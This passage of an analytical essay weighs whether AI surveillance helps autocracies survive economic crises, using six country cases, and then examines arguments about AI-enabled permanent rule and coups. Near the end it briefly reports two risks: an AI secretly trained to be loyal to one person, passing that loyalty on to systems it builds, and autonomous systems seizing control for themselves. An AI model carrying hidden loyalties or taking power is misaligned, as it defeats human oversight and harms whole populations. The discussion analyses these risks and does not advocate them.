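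Yang's result is among the few that bear directly on crises, and it is evidence against the view that AI makes autocracies more resilient. But it concerns censorship and is much less relevant to facial recognition or phone tracking. Language models have also improved greatly since his experiment, and those trained on uncensored text from abroad should recognise more of the criticism that Chinese citizens have been too afraid to write.

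Chinese models also have trouble with political topics. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford University, told Truex that she once asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, and it deleted the conversation when Mao Zedong came up. That would be a serious fault in a tool for analysing public opinion. But Pan notes that some of this censorship happens in the chatbot application rather than in the model, so security agencies could presumably avoid that part.

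Better software also does not remove the conflict between frightening people and learning what they think. People hide their opinions when they know they are being watched, but surveillance cannot frighten them if they don't suspect it. Xu therefore expects governments to keep most repression quiet and publicise a few cases as a warning. This is harder in a crisis, because a government cannot hide thousands of arrests, and people who have not yet spoken out learn to say less.

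## Six autocracies in economic crisis

Large datasets contain too few regime collapses to show whether surveillance helps autocracies survive economic crises. Individual cases cannot settle the question either, but they show which tools governments used, when, and what happened next. Sudan, Venezuela, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Bangladesh and Iran all faced a severe economic shock or protests with economic causes while using digital repression. Two of the six regimes collapsed. In two others, foreign forces captured or killed the leader, and the regime continued under a successor.

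| | Economic shock | Digital tools | Protest | Who stayed and who left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 2018–19 | Inflation of about 70%; bread price tripled in some towns | Spyware; social media blocked for 68 days | Four months, ending in a mass sit-in at army headquarters | Generals turned on the president | Regime fell in April 2019; civil war since 2023 |
| Venezuela, since 2014 | Output fell by about 75% from 2013 to 2021; hyperinflation | Benefits database and phone app; blocked websites | Mass protests in 2014, 2017, 2019 and 2024 | Army command and ruling party stayed loyal | US forces seized the president in January 2026; his vice president took over |
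| Cuba, since 2021 | Output fell by about 11% in 2020; official inflation of 77% in 2021 | State-owned internet monopoly; internet cuts and blocked apps | Thousands in about 50 places on one day in July 2021; smaller protests later | Party, army and police stayed loyal | Regime survived the protests |
| Kazakhstan, January 2022 | Price of vehicle gas doubled; no recession | City cameras; internet shutdown for about five days | From one oil town to the largest city in two days | Army stayed loyal; president arrested the security chief; about 2,500 Russian-led troops arrived | Regime survived; former president lost his remaining power |
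| Bangladesh, 2024 | Inflation of about 10%; foreign reserves more than halved in three years | Phone interception; nationwide internet shutdown | Five weeks of protest, ending in a march on the capital | Army would not keep shooting | Prime minister fled in August 2024; elected government since February 2026 |
| Iran, since December 2025 | Currency collapse; inflation of 42% in December 2025 and 91% in November 2026 | Facial recognition, phone tracking, drones; total shutdown | Millions in all 31 provinces | Security forces stayed loyal | Foreign strikes killed the supreme leader in February 2026; his son succeeded him |

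The shocks differed widely. Venezuela lost most of its economy, Kazakhstan's economy was growing when the protests began, and Bangladesh had two years of rising prices but no crash.

### Where the army refused

Omar al-Bashir had ruled Sudan since 1989. The country lost most of its oil when South Sudan became independent in 2011, and by late 2018 the government could no longer afford to keep bread cheap. On 19 December, after the price of a loaf tripled in the town of Atbara, protesters burned down the ruling party's office there. The government blocked Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp two days later, but many people got around the block with virtual private networks (VPNs).

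Sudan's intelligence service had bought Italian spyware years earlier and had a unit that monitored social media. It arrested many leaders of the Sudanese Professionals Association, an unofficial union of doctors, teachers and other professionals that called most of the marches, but neighbourhood committees kept the protests going. In April 2019 a huge crowd camped outside army headquarters, and when security agents attacked the protesters, some soldiers fired back to protect them. The generals removed Bashir five days after the sit-in began.

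The generals then tried to end the sit-in themselves. On 3 June paramilitaries attacked the camp and killed more than 100 people, and the generals cut off almost all internet access for five weeks. Hundreds of thousands of people still marched on 30 June, after organisers spread the word through leaflets, text messages and home visits. The generals agreed to share power that summer, took it back in a coup in 2021, and have been at war with the paramilitaries since April 2023.

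Students began the protests in Bangladesh after a court restored a rule in June 2024 that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Years of high inflation and a shortage of good jobs for graduates had made those posts more valuable. The government of Sheikh Hasina, prime minister since 2009, had a national centre that could intercept phone calls and internet traffic.

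In late July, detectives detained six of the students' best-known organisers and released a video in which the six called off the protests. Other organisers said the police had forced them to make it, and the protests grew. Preventive surveillance is meant to make such detentions possible, but the police could find these organisers without software because they had appeared on television. The detentions also came too late to stop the protests, because security forces had already killed a large number of people, which infuriated many Bangladeshis who did not care about job quotas.

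The government shut down the internet nationwide for about five days, and mobile data for longer. The UN human rights office estimates that up to 1,400 people died in the protests, most of them shot by security forces. With the police overwhelmed, the government needed the army to stop the crowds that marched on Dhaka on 5 August. The army refused, and Hasina flew to India. Both cases support Lian's argument that rulers who use surveillance still depend on people who can disobey.

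### Venezuela, Cuba and Kazakhstan

Venezuela's regime survived the deepest economic collapse of the six. *Why Economic Crises Do Not Always Topple Autocrats* attributes its survival to the money it directed to people who could have overthrown it. Military commanders received oil revenue, and loyalists could buy foreign currency cheaply. The government also distributed subsidised food boxes, and after the nationwide power cuts of 2019 it restored electricity first in areas that had voted for Nicolás Maduro.

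The digital tool that mattered most was the system for distributing benefits. *The political economy of digital authoritarianism* (Conduit 2025) describes Sistema Patria, an app that gives the government access to the contents of users' phones. Pensioners who install it receive more money, and university professors who did so received a bonus worth three times their annual salary. Software like this lets governments target co-optation more precisely, and it works best in a crisis, when people are least able to refuse the money. It relies on a database and payments, and would work much the same without AI.

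Nearly eight million people have left Venezuela, more than a quarter of its population. Many of them would probably have protested had they stayed. When people protested after the disputed election of July 2024, the government asked citizens to report them through another app, and police arrested more than 2,000 people within weeks.

Domestic surveillance did not protect Maduro from American forces, who captured him in a raid in January 2026 and flew him to New York for trial. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took office within days, with the same party and army. By the definition used here, the regime survived his removal, although it now governs under heavy American pressure.

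Cuba's protests of 11 July 2021 were the largest since the revolution of 1959. They began in a town near Havana where people were angry about power cuts and shortages of food and medicine. Cubans had had mobile internet for less than three years, and live video of the first protest helped the unrest spread across the island within hours. The government cut the internet that afternoon and blocked messaging apps for several days, which was easy because the state owns the only provider.

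The protests were mostly over within two days, and police killed one person. A shutdown is more likely to have made a difference here than in the other five cases, because the protests had spread online and ended without mass killing. But the police also arrested more than 1,000 people, many of whom they identified from videos of the marches, and courts imposed sentences of up to 25 years. More than a million Cubans, about a tenth of the population, have emigrated since. Neighbourhood committees have also watched residents since 1960, and none of these methods required AI.

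On 1 January 2022 Kazakhstan's government lifted a price cap on liquefied gas, which many people there use to run their cars. The price doubled overnight in the oil town of Zhanaozen. Drivers blocked roads there on 2 January, and by 4 January large crowds had gathered 2,000 kilometres away in Almaty, the country's biggest city. Almaty had a dense network of police cameras, but rioters burned its city hall on 5 January and briefly took over the airport.

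President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev shut down the internet, publicly ordered troops to fire without warning, and asked Russia and its allies for help. By the official count, 238 people died. Kazakh forces did most of the shooting, while the foreign troops mostly guarded airports and public buildings. Their arrival probably mattered most as a signal to Kazakh officers and officials that Russia backed Tokayev and that abandoning him would be unwise.

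Tokayev also used the crisis to take over the security council from his predecessor, Nursultan Nazarbayev, and had the head of the intelligence service arrested for treason. The government says that insiders used the protests to attempt a coup. Whether or not that is true, the intelligence service did not stop the unrest from reaching Almaty. If it is true, surveillance failed badly, because the man in charge of much of it was one of the plotters.

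### How Iran's protests started despite the surveillance

Iran's government had far more surveillance technology than any of the other five. Monitoring of phones, apps and web traffic is built into the country's networks, according to The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026). *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) used leaked contracts to show that Iranian authorities secretly acquired the Russian facial recognition program FindFace in 2019. Both the intelligence ministry and the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the clerical regime, used it.

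FindFace can identify people on live video and search old recordings for a face. It also records who appears together, so officers can list a person's friends and relatives. One 2021 contract covered 200 cameras and cost nearly nine billion rials, which Abdelilah and Métézeau put at about €180,000. The licence has no end date, so the government does not have to pay to renew it in a crisis.

A few months before the protests, after Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, police also announced that they had arrested 21,000 "suspects", and officials disabled the SIM cards of journalists and activists, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026).

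Protests still broke out on 28 December 2025, after the rial suddenly collapsed. They began with shopkeepers in Tehran's Grand Bazaar, many of whom sold imported goods and could not set prices because the exchange rate kept changing. Everyone in the country could see the same rate on the same day. As in China in November 2022, thresholds for protest fell everywhere at once, and few of the protesters were known dissidents. Cameras also do little to deter a shopkeeper who closes his shop, because he has no anonymity to lose.

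The government's early response gave people time to see that others were protesting. President Masoud Pezeshkian wrote on 29 December that officials should listen to the protesters, and the head of the central bank resigned. Security forces began killing protesters in some provinces around 31 December, but Ali Khamenei did not publicly call for action against "rioters" until 3 January. Merchants like those protesting had helped bring the clerics to power in 1979, which may be one reason for the hesitation. By about 7 January protests had spread to at least 46 cities, according to UN News' *Fact-finding mission urges Iran to end protest violence and restore internet* (2026).

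The police also had few organisers to arrest because the protests were largely leaderless. Reza Pahlavi, the son of the last shah, called for people to come out together on 8 January, but he lives in the United States. Software that maps a person's contacts is of little use when protesters are strangers responding to the same broadcast.

The government waited 11 days before imposing a total internet shutdown, and Conduit's research suggests a possible reason. Iran's three mobile operators belong to institutions and businessmen close to the regime, and all three complained about the disruption to their business during the protests of 2022. The head of one, RighTel, told the communications minister in an open letter that its revenue had fallen significantly. Shutdowns therefore hurt some of the insiders whose loyalty a ruler needs, and the harm is greater in a recession, when those insiders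 are already losing money. In 2022 the government mostly limited shutdowns to particular cities or times of day.

It is also unclear how well Iran's facial recognition worked. The Stimson Center reports that the authorities used CCTV footage to identify and arrest demonstrators during the 2022 protests, but officers can do that without facial recognition. The contracts show what the government bought but not how many cameras it connected, and 200 cameras is very few for a country of about 90 million people. Many protesters covered their faces, and some climbed poles and smashed the cameras.

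### What stopped the protests

On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines while millions of people were in the streets. Security forces fired into crowds with rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns. One Tehran hospital received more than 200 injured people in an hour. The next day the country's security council reportedly ordered forces to act "without any restraint". The streets were mostly quiet by 16 January.

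Nobody knows how many people died, partly because Iran has not let UN investigators into the country. The government reported 3,117 deaths. A human rights organisation cited by the UN investigators put the toll at more than 7,000, and a country bulletin, *Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*, gives a range of 12,000 to 20,000. Abdelilah and Métézeau cite early estimates of more than 30,000 deaths in two days.

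The 2022 protests lasted for months, although the Stimson Center reports that security forces killed over 500 people and detained 22,000. In January 2026, even by the documented count, security forces killed about 13 times as many protesters, most of them within three days. The shutdown was also much more complete than in 2022. The government may have had more cameras than in 2022, but it had the same cameras in December, when the protests were growing. On 8 January, it suddenly increased its use of force and cut communications, so one or both of these probably ended the protests.

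The effect of the shooting is hard to separate from the shutdown's, because they started within hours of each other. The shutdown stopped people from arranging where to meet, but it also hid the killings from people in other neighbourhoods, some of whom might have stayed at home had they known. Evidence from the other countries suggests that a shutdown alone would not have been enough. Sudan's second shutdown lasted five weeks without preventing a huge march, and Bangladesh's did not keep Hasina in power.

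Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed*, summarising CNN's reporting, says the government also used surveillance drones during the crackdown. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher, told Abdelilah and Métézeau that he assumes FindFace was running at the time, but nobody has been able to verify this. Even if it was, identifying protesters would not have dispersed them. The government still needed men who would shoot, and it had them. No senior commander is known to have changed sides, and foreign militias reportedly helped.

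### Tracing protesters afterwards

AI-enabled surveillance appears to have mattered much more after the streets had emptied. Cameras keep recording during an internet shutdown, and FindFace can process the stored video later. Fatemi points out that this lets the police identify people without sending officers into the streets, and arrest them when things are calmer. According to the Lowy Institute, software that monitors network traffic can similarly connect people's digital traces with camera footage after a shutdown has ended.

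Iranian authorities detained people and questioned them for hours based on facial recognition and phone data, according to Iranians and a government security official cited by The Irish Times. CBS News reports that an activist group said officials were using street and shop cameras and drone footage to follow protesters to their homes or workplaces. CircleID reports that others received text messages saying the authorities had recorded their "presence at illegal gatherings", and that some lost their SIM cards or had trouble using their bank accounts.

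The UN investigators cite an estimate that the police had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February. The published counts do not include how the police found each person. Amnesty International describes arrests at checkpoints, in workplaces, in hospitals and during night raids on homes. Some of these arrests, such as those of wounded people in hospitals, require no technology.

A widely reported estimate is that five million people protested. If so, about one in 100 of them was arrested. About one in 700 died if the toll was about 7,000, or one in 170 if it was about 30,000. Cameras and phone records keep protesters in danger for months after they get home, when they would otherwise have been fairly safe. This may be the main thing surveillance adds to a crackdown, and it probably matters more for the next protest than for the one that has just ended.

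It did not immediately prevent further protests. On 21 February, when the new university term began, students protested on several campuses and continued for days. A week later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei, and Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu called on Iranians to overthrow the government. Some people danced in the streets and many chanted from their rooftops, but there was no uprising. The Revolutionary Guards sent a text message on 1 March warning that they would treat any disruption as cooperation with the enemy.

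That threat was credible partly because people knew the government could identify them. But the killings had happened less than two months earlier, bombs were falling, and Pahlavi later told people to stay at home. Each of these could have kept people indoors even without surveillance.

Since then repression has intensified. Amnesty International counted more than 6,000 arbitrary arrests after the war began. Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) describes the fiercest repression in decades, with televised confessions and frequent news of executions. It reports that many Iranians who are tempted to protest are too afraid to do so. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) found in June that internet access had become slower and more heavily censored after the war.

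Iran's economy has become much worse. Its statistics office put inflation at 91 percent for the month ending 21 November, according to Galestan (2026), in *Iran’s Food Inflation Exceeds 114% as Industrial Action Persists*, an article on the website of an exiled opposition group. Inflation had been 42 percent when the protests began in December 2025. If hardship alone produced protest, more people would be protesting now than then, but far fewer are. Repression as a whole has clearly made protesting riskier in Iran, but the killings, the executions, the war and the surveillance all came within a few months, so it is unclear from this comparison how much each contributed.

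People have turned to strikes, which cameras do less to deter. Lorry drivers went on strike over costs in November 2026, under the slogan in the title of The National's *Twenty cities, one voice* (2026). *Iran's Teachers Back Nationwide Truckers' Strike as Parliamentary Pressure on Government Intensifies* (Taghati, 2026), from the same opposition website, reports that the strike was still going on 5 December with support from teachers' associations. The authorities can identify strikers from freight records, without facial recognition. But a strike gives soldiers no crowd to shoot at, and jailing thousands of drivers would leave fewer people to move the country's food. The government can still threaten individual drivers or make concessions, and it is too early to say how the strike will end.

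### What AI can take credit for

In Sudan, Venezuela, Cuba and Bangladesh, AI seems to have played little or no part in the outcome. Kazakhstan's cameras may have helped the police find suspects later, but the president survived because his troops fired and Russia supported him. In Iran, the January protests would probably have ended much the same way without facial recognition, but fewer people would have been arrested afterwards, and some who have stayed at home since might have protested again.

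This judgment covers only what happened after each crisis began. Surveillance may have prevented smaller protests in the years before, or kept opposition groups so weak that nobody was ready to take over when crowds appeared. Iran's protesters had no organisation inside the country that could negotiate with generals or form a government. Sudan's had the Professionals Association, and Bangladesh's had a network of student organisers and established opposition parties. This difference may have affected whether soldiers thought the protesters could win. But prisons, exile and executions had been destroying Iran's opposition since the 1980s, so its weakness is not good evidence for the effect of cameras.

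Internet shutdowns have no clear relationship with survival in these cases. The governments of Sudan, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Bangladesh and Iran all cut or blocked the internet, and two of those five regimes fell. Regimes that killed more people did not consistently survive either. Bangladesh's security forces killed far more people than Cuba's or Kazakhstan's, and Hasina lost power. The clearest difference is that the army abandoned the ruler in Sudan and Bangladesh, the two regimes that fell, but not in the four that survived.

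That pattern is partly circular, since an army's desertion is often how a regime falls. It also doesn't explain why soldiers stayed loyal elsewhere. In Iran, the Revolutionary Guards run businesses and would probably lose everything if the clerics fell, whereas Bangladesh's generals could expect to keep their posts under a new government. Money and ideology explain the difference in loyalty better than technology does. Rulers may also have monitored their officers closely in the countries where nobody defected, but there is little evidence about this.

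### Crises that stayed quiet

These six countries are a poor sample for measuring how well surveillance works, because this section includes only crises that many people noticed. If surveillance ever prevented protest completely, few people would write about the economic crisis.

The missing cases could greatly change how dangerous an economic crisis appears to be for a monitored autocracy. Two of the six collapsed, which suggests serious danger. If 24 other monitored autocracies had comparable crises and stayed quiet, however, the true rate would be two in 30, or about 7 percent. Judging whether that is low would require the same count for lightly monitored regimes.

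Egypt is the most obvious case of an economic crisis without a large uprising. Its currency lost about two-thirds of its value against the dollar between March 2022 and March 2024, and inflation reached 38 percent in September 2023. Egypt has extensive online surveillance, but it also has a history of mass protest. When activists abroad called for protests on 11 November 2022, police arrested hundreds of people in advance, and hardly anyone came.

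This looks like successful prevention, and some of the arrests followed posts on social media. But police also stopped people in the street and searched their phones by hand, and many Egyptians remembered the killings of 2013. Foreign money helped too. The United Arab Emirates agreed to a $35 billion investment deal in February 2024, and the International Monetary Fund enlarged its loan to $8 billion soon afterwards. A government with that much support might have stayed in power with much weaker surveillance.

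Laos is a useful comparison for Egypt because it had a similar crisis with far less surveillance technology. Its currency lost about half its value between 2021 and the end of 2023, and inflation reached 41 percent in February 2023. People complained online, but there were no significant protests. Laos is a one-party state with no legal opposition and no independent press. China, its largest creditor, let it postpone debt payments, and many Laotians went to work in Thailand.

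The calm in Laos suggests an autocracy that monitors its citizens can get through an economic crisis peacefully for reasons unrelated to surveillance. To find out how often surveillance is the reason, researchers would have to list every economic crisis in an autocracy, including those that never made the news, and record what surveillance each government had before the crisis began.

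## From longer rule to permanent rule

An autocracy that survives an economic crisis usually falls to something else within a few decades. Some writers fear that one that lasted until it had advanced AI could stay in power forever. They reason mostly from what future AI might do rather than from data on past regimes, and the core of their argument is older than modern AI.

### The argument for permanence

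The economist Bryan Caplan set out the argument in a book chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, and published highlights on Econlib (2005). The most brutal governments of the twentieth century did not last. Hitler's fell after less than 13 years, and the Soviet and Chinese governments became much milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asked whether this kind of rule is inherently short-lived, or whether the world was lucky and future rulers could learn to make it last.

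Caplan argued that a totalitarian government lasts only if its next leaders are as committed as its founders. As long as freer countries exist, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, but leaders who learn from them tend to lose their commitment. He therefore feared any technology that solved this succession problem, and any movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer country to learn from.

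On Econlib (2008) he recalled estimating a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand. A footnote in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives his other estimates, which were 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not shrink and 25 percent if only one country remained. If those were the only two possibilities, his 5 percent would imply about a one in five chance of a single world government. The technology he attached numbers to was genetic screening for personality, so his estimates are weak evidence about AI.

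80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, applies the argument to AI. It names three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: foreign enemies, resistance at home and failed successions. Advanced AI might give one state the weapons to defeat every rival, the surveillance to catch resistance early and a successor that never dies. For roughly the next century, 80,000 Hours estimates a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that someone then attempts it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying the three gives about a 0.3 percent chance of permanent rule.

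All three numbers are guesses, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and the result depends heavily on them. If someone were certain to try, the total would be 1.25 percent. If half of attempts also succeeded, it would be 12.5 percent. The calculation also assumes that the ruler gains a decisive advantage over rivals. A regime might instead use bought or stolen technology to entrench itself in one large country, which 80,000 Hours thinks may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

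*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that a government could make its rules permanent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. In the philosopher William MacAskill's summary of the argument, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a dominant government writes a constitution and trains an AGI with the goal of enforcing it. The government then gives the AGI control of the police and army, or builds every military and police robot to obey the same constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy it. Later versions will learn and change, so the government periodically restarts the original to check that they still have the same goal.

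This procedure could preserve a bill of rights as easily as a dictatorship. For the dictatorship, MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He also thinks that people in a permanent dictatorship might sincerely support it, because the government might be able to design their preferences. A government with that power would not need to watch its citizens, so surveillance would matter only until then.

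In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could seize power in the first place, in democracies as well as autocracies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which Americans still vote, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, but a few very rich people decide everything important.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, brought the fear to a wider audience in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). The essay lists AI-enabled global totalitarianism among the technology's main dangers and calls for strict export controls on critical hardware and legal limits on AI surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considers the remedies more valuable than the warnings. The Decoder is more critical, arguing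 that Amodei's products could strengthen autocracy at home. It points out that Anthropic's model Claude runs in classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants.

A more cautious version of the argument does not depend on AGI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing surveillance tools already shift power from citizens to states. They treat this shift as making a later catastrophe more likely, which is easier to reconcile with the modest effects researchers have measured.

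### What the measured effects add up to

If a regime has the same chance p of falling every year, it lasts 1/p years on average, and its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Frantz and colleagues' baseline for p was 3.7 percent. In their most favourable estimate, which was only borderline significant, a large rise in digital repression lowered p by 1.3 percentage points. The table compares these rates with others from earlier sections.

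| Yearly collapse rate | What the rate represents | Average life | Chance of 100 years | Chance of 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | Baseline for autocracies, 2001–2017 | 27 years | 2.3% | Practically zero |
| 3.3% | More digital repression, comparing each regime with itself | 30 years | 3.5% | Practically zero |
| 2.4% | More digital repression, comparing different regimes | 42 years | 8.8% | About 1 in 35 billion |
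| 2% | No collapses by protest or election | 50 years | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 1% | Regime run by a party | 100 years | 37% | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.07% | Needed for an even chance of 1,000 years | About 1,400 years | 93% | 50% |

The most favourable measured effect adds 15 years to the average regime's life, which matters a great deal to the people who live through those years but falls far short of permanent rule. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would have to prevent about 98 of every 100 collapses that now occur.

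Resilience to economic crises would add less still. Suppose that 15 percent of years are crisis years, and that the risk of collapse is 7 percent in those years and 3.1 percent in others, for an average of about 3.7 percent. If surveillance removed all the extra risk from crises, the average annual risk would fall to 3.1 percent. The average regime would last 32 years instead of 27, and its chance of reaching a century would rise from 2.3 to 4.3 percent. Economic crises are too rare to account for most of the risk that a regime faces over a century.

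A constant rate is a simplification, partly because regimes differ. Suppose half of all regimes have a 6 percent yearly risk and half have a 1 percent risk. A regime with the average risk, 3.5 percent, would have a 2.8 percent chance of lasting a century. But 18 percent of the mixed group would last that long, nearly all of them from the low-risk half. A few very old autocracies, such as Oman's, are therefore unsurprising. The chance of lasting a thousand years is still only about 1 in 46,000, because even the low-risk regimes face a 1 percent risk every year.

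The risk could also fall over time, which would help the argument for permanence much more. MacAskill describes rulers who are very likely to stay in power for 10 years and use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime with a 90 percent chance of surviving each stage would have a 48 percent chance of surviving the first seven, which cover 1,270 years. An ordinary autocracy has about a 69 percent chance of surviving 10 years. If it had the same chance of surviving each later stage, it would have a 7 percent chance of lasting 1,270 years.

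These results depend entirely on the assumption that the yearly risk halves at every stage, and nobody has observed a regime repeatedly halving its risk. Some forms of protection seem to wear off instead. Chen and Zhan found that people in China complied less as they got used to surveillance, and Tunisia's regime fell despite one of the highest digital repression scores in the world. The measured effects of surveillance do not come close to making a regime permanent, so the case for permanence depends on changes that have not happened yet.

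Several of these changes would have to happen together, because the risks from separate dangers add up. Suppose a regime faces four dangers, each with a 0.9 percent chance of ending it in any given year, and technology eliminates three. The fourth would still end the regime after about 110 years on average, and the regime's chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 8,000.

### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

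Omar al-Bashir and Sheikh Hasina lost power when their armies stopped protecting them. AI systems that could patrol, arrest and shoot without human help would remove this danger. An economic crisis can weaken soldiers' loyalty, because inflation can wipe out their wages while their relatives join the protests. Armed drones need electricity, spare parts and software, but a ruler who can pay for those would not also have to keep hundreds of thousands of military families content.

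Machines would also make brutality less risky for the ruler. Caplan argued on Econlib (2010) that the Soviet Union fell because Mikhail Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough, and that a leader like Stalin would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. But a ruler who wants a massacre needs people to carry it out, and Krishnarajan's work suggests that officers who do not want to shoot at crowds may remove the ruler instead. Machines would remove that restraint. The ruler might rarely need to use them, since Caplan argues in his chapter that past totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power.

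However, an army that obeys whoever controls its software is also easier to take over. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, from 80,000 Hours, describes three ways this could happen. The designers may have built the army to obey a single official, who can then turn it against everyone else. Somebody may have trained the AI to be secretly loyal to them, and that AI could pass the loyalty on to other systems it helps to build. Or a rival may hack it.

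AI soldiers would reduce the risk that the army refuses to shoot, but could increase the risk of a coup. A traditional coup plotter risks exposure every time he sounds out a colleague, whereas an engineer who can change the army's instructions without help does not have to approach anyone.

A ruler could guard against this by requiring several people to approve any major change to the system. But those people would become a new elite. Each would know that the regime depended on them, and the ruler would have to keep them loyal through every economic crisis. They would be cheaper to pay than soldiers because there would be far fewer of them, but losing the loyalty of even one or two might bring down the regime.

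The ruler would also have to trust the AI itself. Machines that can control a country without human help could do so for themselves if their goals differed from the ruler's, and there would be no human army left to stop them. A crisis makes misplaced trust more likely, because a government that expects its unpaid troops to desert has a strong reason to replace them with machines that haven't been properly tested. 80,000 Hours expects militaries to be cautious about autonomous systems in normal times but worries that competition or conflict could rush them into using these systems.

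### A ruler who never needs a successor

Caplan argues on Econlib that dictatorships soften with age because revolutions bring risk-taking fanatics to power, while established regimes attract cautious careerists, who greatly outnumber the fanatics after two generations. An AI that pursued the founder's goals would not soften in this way, nor would a ruler who used advanced medicine to stay alive. Several rulers have already tried to extend their lives. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il-Sung received transfusions of young people's blood, and longevity research funded by Nursultan Nazarbayev's government in Kazakhstan reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink.

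Removing succession would help a regime in an economic crisis mainly by leaving insiders without a successor to rally around. When a ruler is old or ill, ministers and generals are already thinking about who will come next, and a currency collapse gives them a reason to hurry. They would have less to gain from plotting if everyone expected the same ruler to still be in power in 50 years.

But replacing leaders is less dangerous to regimes than Caplan's argument suggests. Iran's clerical regime has outlived two supreme leaders, the second of whom died during an economic crisis. Geddes and colleagues found that most changes of leader since the Second World War left the regime in place. Succession changes a regime's policies more often than it ends the regime, so an immortal ruler would do more to make those policies permanent than to keep the regime in power.

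Keeping the same policies can endanger a regime in a crisis. Caplan says China was lucky that Mao's eventual successor was a pragmatist, Deng Xiaoping. The Communist Party was lucky too, because Deng moved towards a market economy and the growth that followed probably helped the party stay in power. An immortal Mao, or an AI faithful to his ideas, might have kept the old economic policy until the regime collapsed.

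Repression can make this problem worse. Sonin argues in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that dictators who repress rivals become safer in the short run but come to rely on loyal subordinates instead of competent ones, so their mistakes get bigger. His examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. An economic crisis offers many chances for such mistakes, and a ruler who stayed in office for centuries would face many crises.

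MacAskill expects superintelligent advisers to prevent most such errors. They could do so if the ruler fixed only a broad goal, such as keeping the party in power, and let the AI change everything else. Such an AI could have adopted Deng's reforms itself. The regime might then last, but after a few centuries little might remain of the order its founders wanted to preserve. Fixing that order more precisely would leave the AI less room to respond to a crisis.

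### An economy that needs few workers

Iran's government cannot easily jail all its striking lorry drivers, because they move the country's food. If the lorries drove themselves, a strike would not hurt the government. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about taxes. Even a selfish government now has some reason to look after its people, because healthy, contented workers produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, the workers' output and taxes would largely stop mattering to the government.

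Such a government would resemble resource-rich autocracies, where Krishnarajan found that crises harmed leaders much less. If its money came from data centres, a recession among citizens would hardly affect it, and it could keep paying its supporters and police. If the automated economy also grew quickly, the government could afford to buy off nearly everyone. *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of a book by the economist Ronald Wintrobe, describes his view that economic growth makes people in a totalitarian state more loyal, which lets the regime repress them more. By the same logic, a recession should weaken such a regime, and a regime whose economy seldom had recessions would rarely face that danger.

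The transition to such an economy could be more dangerous for a ruler than the economy itself. If a third of the population lost their jobs to automation within a few years, millions of people would share the same grievance at once, as Iranians did when the rial collapsed. Unless the army was already automated, the ruler would need human soldiers to control them, and many of those soldiers would have relatives who had lost their jobs. A government that automated its workforce before its army would therefore face its worst economic crisis while still depending on soldiers who could refuse to shoot.

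Dependence on a few AI companies would also create a new set of powerful insiders. In a scenario that 80,000 Hours imagines for the 2030s, AI companies pay most of the federal government's tax revenue and supply the systems that advise it, and their executives gradually come to control the government. A ruler who needed a few companies instead of millions of workers would have fewer people to satisfy, but each would have far more bargaining power. The ruler could nationalise the companies, but would then depend on the engineers who ran them.

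Relying on one industry for revenue is also risky, as oil exporters know. If foreign customers stopped buying a country's AI services, or a rival built better models, the government could lose most of its income in a year. Citizens would then lose their benefits and have no wages to fall back on.

### No outside rivals

Rival states endanger autocracies directly as well as by setting an example. Domestic surveillance did not protect the leaders of Venezuela and Iran from foreign forces in early 2026. The 3.7 percent collapse rate leaves out two American invasions, so it understates the risk from abroad. To last a thousand years, a regime would have to survive every change in military technology as well as every recession.

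An autocracy could become safe from other countries by defeating them all. MacAskill expects that if AI starts to improve itself quickly, a small lead could soon become decisive, and that one country or alliance would probably end up far stronger than the rest. He also describes how regimes could become safe without conquest. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it and stayed that way, each government could keep what it had indefinitely. Autocracies could then survive alongside democracies, but Caplan's dilemma would remain, because the autocracies' future leaders could still learn from abroad.

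Other countries have strong reasons to prevent a single state from dominating them, and several have nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of success at 5 percent, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. No totalitarian state has come close to ruling the world, although communist governments ruled about a third of its people in the mid-1980s.

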